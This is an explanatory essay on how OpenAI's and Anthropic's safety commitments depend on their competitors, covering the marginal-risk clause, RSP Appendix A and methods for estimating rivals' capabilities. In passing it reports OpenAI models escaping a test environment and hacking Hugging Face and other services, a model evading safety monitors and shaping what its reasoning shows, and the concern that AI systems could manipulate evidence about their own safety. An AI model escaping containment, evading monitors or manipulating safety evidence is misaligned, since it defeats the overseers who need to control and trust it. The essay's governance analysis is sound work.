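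No single score measures how protective a company's safeguards are, so people can disagree about which company's are stronger. One company may refuse more harmful requests while another is better at catching people who get around the refusals. Outside researchers could use the information OpenAI promises to share to test the comparison. Refusals would be easier to test than monitoring, because anyone with an account can probe them, while outsiders can't see the monitoring.

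In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz criticizes a different change in the same update, OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the risks it tracks. He accepts that much of the response to AI persuasion has to come from society, but says this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". The same reply could be made about adjusting safeguards, since a rival's share of the responsibility for an attack does not cancel OpenAI's. The reply is weaker here, though, because if attackers would switch to the rival's model, OpenAI's stricter safeguards would burden honest users and protect hardly anyone.

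The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version clearly better than the old one but complains that its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This weakness affects the marginal-risk clause because OpenAI describes its lists of safeguards as illustrations, not a checklist, which leaves outsiders with no fixed standard for detecting an adjustment. OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards at the next launch and call them sufficient without invoking the clause that requires an announcement.

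*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader criticism, as its title suggests. Even if that criticism is right about the framework as a whole, the marginal-risk clause usefully commits OpenAI to admitting publicly that it has lowered a requirement because of a rival. That admission would expose the company to criticism and give the rival a chance to dispute the facts. This commitment is probably the most valuable of the clause's protections, because people outside OpenAI can tell whether the company has kept it.

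### The pauses of July and August 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have used the option, as it has not made the public acknowledgement the clause requires. Rivals' safeguards may still have influenced its launches through the Safety Advisory Group's review. Its best-documented safety decisions since 2025 strengthened safeguards.

Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment and also hacked four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by immediately stopping frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then allowed the work to resume in stages under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning,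 in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

On 7 August, OpenAI separately announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the large training run on 28 August, by which time it had concluded that the model was Critical.

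OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before releasing Astra on 3 September. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers at first. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning shows, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

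OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of the work it monitored, and it acknowledged that these measures delayed its research. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not slow down with it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI still slowed down, and Altman explained that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety and alignment.

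The pauses show that OpenAI will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage for safety, which is evidence against the most cynical reading of the clause. But they are weak evidence of how it would use the clause, because most of them concerned the danger of OpenAI's own models escaping or attacking others. A rival's release does not reduce that danger, so the marginal-risk argument would have offered little excuse to continue. A better test would come if a rival sold a model as capable as Astra to anyone who wanted it, while OpenAI was losing customers because of its restrictions.

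OpenAI also departed somewhat from its own text. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and the framework called for halting development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for that level. Instead, OpenAI continued some work on Astra under stricter controls and released the model without first publishing a new version of the framework. It did explain its safeguards in public posts. But the framework has no settled Critical standard, so it would be hard to tell how much any future adjustment had lowered it.

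OpenAI's leaders have since argued for a different response to careless rivals. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, told reporters in August that developers should start building tools for coordinating the pace of development across labs and countries. In September he wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In its 30 November proposal for shared limits, OpenAI said that its own pause had hurt its competitive position and that a lab holding back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Shared standards would reduce that disadvantage by requiring more of rivals, rather than by letting OpenAI do less, as the marginal-risk clause would.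 If enough developers adopted such standards and kept to them, OpenAI would rarely have reason to use the clause.

### The clause since 2025

Version 2 is still the latest published version of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, and OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current text. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep the marginal-risk clause. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, including writing safety arguments before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

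The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published on 28 May 2026, does not repeat the clause, but it does not cancel it either. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the newer framework, if the risk left over after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds further protections, with no exception for when a rival releases a model without safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to this framework within 30 days.

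An adjustment under the Preparedness Framework would therefore still have to pass this second test for any model that the newer document covers. The test also covers smaller disasters, down to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A change that added little risk of thousands of deaths could still add substantial risk of these smaller disasters. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and its assessments may draw on "insights from other deployed models", so rivals could still affect the result.

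### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta have also made parts of their policies depend on other developers. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This is broader than OpenAI's clause, since it could apply to the whole framework and does not require a particular rival to have released a model without safeguards.

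Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025, which OpenAI credits with helping to shape its own criteria for tracking a risk, put the comparison with rivals into the risk threshold itself. A model reached the critical level only if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta's might no longer meet that condition, and Meta could then treat it as less dangerous. In the same situation, OpenAI would still have to call its own model Critical and justify any weaker safeguards.

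## Anthropic's commitments that depend on its competitors

For about sixteen months, Anthropic had a clause much like OpenAI's option to adjust its safeguards, and Anthropic wrote its version first. Every edition of the Responsible Scaling Policy has contained some provision about other developers. The early provisions allowed Anthropic to do less if another developer was reckless, while the current ones, in Appendix A, require it to do more if it is well ahead or if its rivals are careful.

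### Exceptions for reckless rivals, 2023 to 2026

Version 1.0, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause training more capable models whenever it could not meet the policy's safety requirements for them. Its one exception concerning other developers was for an extreme emergency. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible.

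A commercial rival with poor safeguards would not have met this condition. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic argued that the world might need its models for defense, not that they would add little risk. That argument could justify a release that added a good deal of risk, which is a reason to keep such an exception for emergencies.

A note in version 2.0, from October 2024, contained a much broader exception, which remained until February 2026. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Like OpenAI's later clause, the exception was based on marginal risk. If it did lower its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

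The note was looser than OpenAI's clause in two ways. A rival that was only about to pass a threshold could trigger it, whereas OpenAI must confirm something that has already happened. Anthropic also did not promise to stay more protective than the careless rival. But OpenAI has no equivalent of Anthropic's promise to seek regulation, which is the only part of either clause that would do anything about the rival. The change log on Anthropic's policy page records no use of the note.

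### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards with two lists for each capability threshold. The first list covers what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, and the second covers what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but a new Appendix A sets out when it will follow them anyway.

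The main reason Anthropic gave was the collective action problem. On the practical side, it had found lists of required controls for future models too rigid, and it could not say in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic described the old policy as committing it to acceptable risk levels "without regard to" what other developers did. This overstates the contrast with the new policy, since the 2024 note already let Anthropic take a careless rival into account.

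The rewritten policy keeps the note's reasoning but treats marginal risk as an ordinary argument for going ahead, not as grounds for an exception to a rule, though it requires more explanation than the other arguments. If Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must discuss this in a Risk Report, the safety assessment it publishes every three to six months. It must describe how its models and protections compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

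From March 2025, Anthropic's old policy included a threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress, with its own required safeguards. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met the current version of that threshold. The two versions differ in wording, but if the old policy had still been in force, Anthropic would probably have had to show that the safeguards were in place, stop, or invoke the note. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic had already written that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a lower threshold for automating research, and that doing so took judgments "more subjective than we would like".

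GovAI's criticism is that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse, but Mowshowitz is more worried about Anthropic itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) says the prospectus downplays both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals otherwise. If so, the event that makes Appendix A relevant is also the company's main commercial goal. Mowshowitz does credit the new system with making Anthropic more open. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he says he was wrong to doubt the reports at first, because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

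The collective action argument is a good reason to make some promises conditional, but how hard the conditions should be to meet depends on the text of the appendix.

### Anthropic in the lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the current wording of the three commitments, which are the same as in February. The first applies when Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no other competitor will soon develop one. The policy does not define "clear", "soon" or "competitor".

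The second part is hard to satisfy even for a company with a comfortable lead. Suppose four serious competitors each have an independent 10 percent chance of developing a highly capable model in the next six months. The chance that none does is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. To be 95 percent sure that none would, Anthropic would have to put each competitor's chance at no more than about 1.3 percent. It would need to know a great deal about four companies' private research to justify estimates that low.

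If the trigger holds, Anthropic must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed until it does. "Along the lines of" its industry-wide recommendations, this would mean arguing three things about a highly capable model:

- No user, even one with the backing of a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights.
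- Malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, can't use their access to cause one.
- The model has no dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

Anthropic expects the first of these to require security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. On the third, it warns that AI systems may by then have produced much of the evidence about their own safety, and may have manipulated it. No developer could prepare such an argument in a few weeks, so if the commitment ever applied, the delay could be long.

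However, Anthropic can also stop waiting once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Read literally, this means that starting a delay requires more confidence than continuing one. Suppose Anthropic treated 95 percent confidence as clear evidence and anything over 50 percent as belief. If it was 80 percent confident that it had such a lead, it would not have to begin a delay, but it would have to continue one already begun. This is useful because a single rumor about a rival would not be enough to end the delay. But the test depends on Anthropic's own belief, and Anthropic would lose money each week the delay continued.

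The commitment can make Anthropic wait no longer than its lead, minus whatever lead it considers insignificant. If it was eight months ahead and considered two months insignificant, it would wait at most six months, and less if its rivals sped up. Anthropic gives an example in which developers use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so the product of the two grows ninefold. At twice that rate of progress, it would grow 81-fold in a year. A rival with a third of Anthropic's total would need six months to reach Anthropic's current total at the normal rate, but only three at the doubled rate. Highly capable models are supposed to cause this kind of acceleration, so Anthropic's lead could shrink quickly once rivals had them too.

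In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic's real strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. The first commitment would require something similar. But CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, which would leave very little time for that research. If Anthropic considered a lead that short insignificant, the commitment would not require any delay.

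### Competitors with strong safety measures

The second commitment covers a close race among careful companies. It applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay development and deployment as needed until it does. Anthropic promises only its best efforts to find out how careful these competitors are.

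A competitor only has to be able to make its argument, not publish it. But in practice, Anthropic is unlikely to have strong evidence about an argument it hasn't seen. Anthropic acknowledges this when it says the commitments help to the extent that other developers "invest in legible demonstrations" of safety. The commitments would therefore leave Anthropic free to be less careful than a competitor that was careful but secretive.

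Anthropic also doesn't say which competitor it would have to match if some were more careful than others. The most natural reading is that it would have to match all of them, and so in effect the most careful. The commitment would then be demanding, because one unusually cautious company could raise the standard for Anthropic, but also fragile, because a single careless competitor would be enough to release Anthropic from it.

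Unlike the first commitment, this one would require Anthropic to keep delaying even if careful competitors overtook it. This is the most demanding promise in the appendix, and it makes sense, because falling behind is much less dangerous when every company that could take the lead is careful. The delay would presumably end early if a careless competitor appeared, since the condition for it would no longer be met, but Anthropic does not say so.

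### A competitor with a better safeguard

The third commitment, which Anthropic calls general upleveling, is weaker but applies much more widely. It takes effect when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a protection that reduces one of Anthropic's priority risks significantly better than Anthropic's own equivalent does, and that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make "a significant effort" to reach the same standard, but it does not necessarily have to delay anything. The commitment applies even if no one has a highly capable model, and even if the competitor is far behind.

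OpenAI's new monitoring, which takes a good deal of extra computing power, is a possible example. If OpenAI published results showing that the monitoring caught dangerous behavior Anthropic's missed, Anthropic would have to try to match it, provided the cost was similar. Anthropic could argue that the cost was not comparable if it ran many more internal agents than OpenAI and had fewer spare chips.

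No date or event ends this commitment. Anthropic fulfills it by reaching the competitor's standard, or arguably just by trying hard, so outsiders would find it difficult to show a breach. It may be most useful to employees, who could point to a rival's better safeguard and ask why Anthropic had not adopted it. In Amodei's account, pressure from recruits leads rivals to copy Anthropic's responsible practices, and the written upleveling commitment puts similar pressure on Anthropic.

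### The case that the appendix leaves out

The first two commitments apply when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors or when every competitor close to it is careful. They don't cover the case most people worry about, in which Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and a close competitor isn't careful.

| What Anthropic can show about its rivals | What the first two commitments require once Anthropic has a highly capable model |
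|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | A strong argument that risk is contained, with delay as needed while the lead lasts |
| Some have one or soon will, and all of those can argue strongly that risk is contained | Protections at least as good as theirs, with delay as needed |
| Some have one or soon will, and at least one can't make that argument | Nothing |
| Too little to tell which of these is true | Nothing definite; Anthropic uses its best judgment |

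Anthropic deliberately left out the third row because it thinks being cautious alone achieves least in that situation. Unlike the 2024 note, it also makes no special provision there for weakening its safeguards. Anthropic's own planned protections and its duty to explain itself in Risk Reports continue in every row. The fourth row is more troubling because it is the most likely of the four, since companies keep their best models and security arrangements private.

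In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to the policy's appendix saying that the commitments do not prevent it from taking precautions in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the commitments do not apply. Anthropic said that this had been true all along and that readers had asked for clearer language. The sentence is useful because no one at the company can now argue that pausing in other circumstances would break the policy. But it commits Anthropic to very little, since Anthropic promises only to strongly consider a pause.

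### The changing definition of a highly capable model

In version 3.0, Anthropic would consider a model highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

Version 3.4 revised the threshold again to exclude a less obvious case. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, and the tools kept it at its old pace, then AI would have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic would not count this, because the trend might only stay level. The threshold is meant to capture the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

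These revisions left a mismatch between how the policy classifies models and how it defines the threshold for automated AI research. Under Section 3.6 of the current policy, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses the threshold". One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace its whole research staff at competitive cost. The other concerns the pace of progress and has three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase. And continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration. A company can meet all three conditions without any single model crossing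 the threshold, since several models used together might have doubled the pace.

### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic changed what it said about the threshold over about two weeks, in successive versions of its share prospectus, which Zinner compares. In the original filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, basing this on future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

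Anthropic has a good reason to rely on expectations. Measured progress lags behind the research that causes it, so a company that waited for the measurements would act after the acceleration had begun. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Zinner points out that the prospectus does not name the expected models or give a size or date for the acceleration.

In the public version of its August Risk Report, which covered its models up to 15 July, Anthropic said that its leading indicators showed acceleration by less than a factor of 2. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read the private version, calculated that Anthropic's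 own figures implied a factor of 1.97, and thought that the public report understated the acceleration.

A factor of 1.97 is 1.5 percent below the threshold, but nobody can measure the pace of AI progress nearly that precisely, so the number can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, disagreed with Anthropic, finding that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

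METR also did a wider assessment of Anthropic's research in October. AP (2026) reported its main result, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, alongside growing calls for a slowdown. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the details, which match the policy's three conditions fairly well. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

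The first condition is the least certain, because the lower end of METR's range falls well short of a doubling. The baseline also matters. Anthropic said in August that it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused a speedup in 2025. If that faster pace lasted long enough to count as Anthropic's fastest sustained progress without AI's help, meeting the condition would require doubling that pace. METR's estimate already allows for some of this, because its comparison period includes most of 2025.

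Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from the same assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. She also explains how much faster algorithms must improve to reach the threshold. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year. If computing power keeps growing at that rate, 81-fold total growth requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, or three times as fast as before (27 = 3³). Cotra herself estimates that algorithmic progress must be two to three times as fast.

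Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labor and their experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments does not increase, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of *x* takes *x*² times as much effective labor. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labor. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. These figures depend on a very simple model, and Cotra calls them very uncertain. But even the lower ones suggest that a company with such an AI model could quickly get far ahead of a company without one.

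Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment cover its forecasts for future models and much else. Even the unredacted assessment might not settle it, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about what it meant.

### Whether the lead commitment now applies

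The commitment's trigger depends on whether Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to have one. On a strict reading of Section 3.6, it does not have one yet. Anthropic must conclude that a particular model crosses the threshold, and it has said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model when it made the determination, probably does not. On a looser reading, the models Anthropic uses for research are highly capable together, because the pace they produce meets the threshold.

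The choice between these readings matters less because the trigger also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". If Anthropic expects future models to double its rate of progress, it expects to build highly capable ones. Anthropic could deny that this part of the trigger holds only by arguing that those models are too far off to be imminent. That would be awkward, because it told investors on 2 November that it might "imminently meet" the threshold and, eight days later, that it had met it. So the first part probably holds.

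The second part of the condition almost certainly does not hold. OpenAI's best released model is about as capable as Anthropic's, so it would presumably give OpenAI's researchers similar help. Anthropic could argue that its internal models or research tools are better than OpenAI's, and it might be right. But it would also need clear evidence about the unreleased models of OpenAI, Google and every other competitor, and Altman expects that before the year is out, OpenAI will be running a model internally that he considers AGI. Since a single plausible rival is enough to make the condition fail, the lead commitment does not appear to require any delay now.

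Because Anthropic's rivals are nearly level with it, the second commitment is the relevant one, but it probably doesn't apply either. Anthropic would need strong evidence that OpenAI, and any other competitor at or near the threshold, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That would be hard to claim after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards, but in tests its newer model could still sometimes evade its monitors.

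That puts Anthropic in the third or fourth row of the table, where it is free to continue. Anthropic was less definite in the November prospectus, where it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports.

Meeting the threshold still has consequences that do not depend on competitors. For example, Anthropic plans to keep and analyze records of all its critical AI development work and to carry out ambitious research on security. It must also obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model. The choice between the two readings of Section 3.6 does matter for this review requirement, because a model that Anthropic only expects to build would not trigger it.

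### Pacing the whole industry

Anthropic proposes that everyone in a close race slow down together. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. Second, democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has begun working with such evaluators.

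Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as making clear that the rest would have to be industry-wide. This is consistent with the policy, in which Anthropic promises to advocate its recommendations for the industry but does not promise to follow them alone. That position is convenient for a company competing hard, but the numbers support it to some extent. If Anthropic really has a lead of less than a month, stopping alone for three months would put it more than two months behind, and OpenAI and Google would have no more time for safety work than before.

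Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, went further toward acting alone. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a wider effort to control the pace of frontier AI development. He also announced first steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily, including the pause on general releases that Eadicicco reported. He still rejected stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

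A legal speed limit would remove the main weakness of Appendix A. Anthropic would not have to prove that it was ahead, or that all its rivals were careful, before slowing down, because the limit would apply to every company the law covered. Developers the law didn't cover would remain a problem, which is presumably why Amodei's plan includes China.

The release pause does not seem to follow from the lead commitment. Amodei presents Anthropic's steps as a voluntary start on the law he proposes. The pause is also narrower than the commitment. If Anthropic had clear evidence of a lead, it would have to delay both development and deployment until it could argue that the risk was contained. Under a pause on general release, the company can still train new models and use them in its own research, where a highly capable model would have its greatest effect.

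## How a developer learns what its rivals can do

Anthropic needs clear evidence about what every competitor will soon build before it can apply its lead commitment, while OpenAI needs rigorous confirmation of what one competitor has already built or released before it can loosen its safeguards. Neither company can inspect the other's servers, so each has to rely on products, published figures and people. Some evidence, such as a rival's chip purchases, comes early but is vague. Benchmark scores are more precise but usually come only after the rival starts selling its model.

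### Released models and their scores

The best way to learn what a rival's model can do is to use it. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe how their research group, Epoch AI, tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Working offline and without human input, the model turned published security fixes that had not yet reached users into attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. This is about the strongest evidence of a dangerous ability that a test can provide. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, but they think better prompting or a stronger model might succeed. A failed test rarely shows that a model lacks an ability.

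To compare models overall, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's index value *C* to its expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *D* is the index value at which a model would score 50 percent, and *a* is how steeply scores rise around that point. If *a* is 0.1 (an invented value), a model 5 points above another on the index would score 62 percent on a test where the weaker model scores 50, but only 97 percent on a test where the weaker model scores 95. It is therefore hard to tell from easy tests which of two strong models is better.

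Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, set a record of 174 on the index when it came out on 9 November 2026, beating the 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Hong describes them as the two models at the top of the index in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Even the 5-point record was weak evidence of a lead. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, which suggests that the top score rises by very roughly 2 points a month. At that rate, 5 points is two and a half months of progress, and Fable 5.2 came out about two months after Astra. Anthropic may have scored higher mostly because it had released a model more recently.

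Epoch now also calculates how likely one model is to be more capable than another. It gives Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That would hardly count as the "clear evidence" Anthropic's lead commitment requires, even though anyone can test both models. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked them in the opposite order, with Opus 5.5 at 58 and Astra at 53, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

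General scores also don't correspond to the thresholds in the clauses. Hong tested six models, including the top two on the index, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A record score on the index is therefore far from proof that a model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff.

### The gap to open-weight models

Open-weight models matter to these clauses because they set a minimum for what every competitor can do. Any company with enough chips can run the best of them without training or stealing a model.

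*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, then finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a Claude model released 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

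The 64-day figure somewhat overstates how far behind Moonshot itself was. Willison was already using the model through Moonshot's paid service on 23 October, 12 days before the weights came out, so by then Moonshot was at most 52 days behind the public frontier.

In cybersecurity the gap looks wider. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months on its *Open-weight models* page on 16 October, a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models of similar ability and counts the months between their releases. The two organizations tested different models, so their figures don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

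How far behind a rival appears can depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers tune their models to tests they can see. A company that judged its rivals by public benchmarks could therefore think they were several months closer than they are.

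### Models that companies keep to themselves

All these figures use release dates, because outsiders can only test models they have access to. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In the policies, what matters is often the best model a rival holds, so a developer has to correct for the time each company keeps its models private:

lead = gap between public models + own head start − rival's head start

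A company's head start here is how far its best internal model is ahead of its best public one. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, is level with a rival on public benchmarks and has a four-month head start. If the rival's head start could be anywhere from zero to six months, Larch might be anywhere from four months ahead to two months behind, and better benchmarks would not narrow that range.

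OpenAI and Anthropic both hold unreleased models. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a chart of OpenAI's progress that included an unreleased model from that month. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month.

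Labs rarely share this kind of data, and even these two charts don't show which company is ahead. Both plot pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it is trained to solve problems and act as an assistant. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from later training.

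### Computing power

A rival's chips and data centers give the earliest warning, because it needs them before it can train a model. By Epoch's count, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which is a good reason to expect American companies to train the largest models. But a national total doesn't show how much computing power one company uses for one training run, and companies usually keep that secret.

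Outsiders have misjudged how much computing power even a well-known company uses. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people generally overestimate the computing power behind its models. He said most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, adds that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but has no access to their training data. Anthropic therefore has the same difficulty judging its rivals.

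Mistakes about a company's efficiency can badly distort an estimate of a lead. At the normal rate of progress in Anthropic's example, an outsider who knew exactly how many chips a company used but underestimated its efficiency by a factor of three would place the company six months behind its true position.

Better disclosure would help developers judge what their rivals can do. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much of their computing power goes to improving capabilities, serving customers and other work, with an outside auditor checking the figures. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. They worry most about loopholes such as using outside computing power without reporting it and labeling capabilities research as something else. Even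 with accurate figures, a developer would know only how much effort a rival was making and would still have to guess the results.

### Risk reports and outside evaluators

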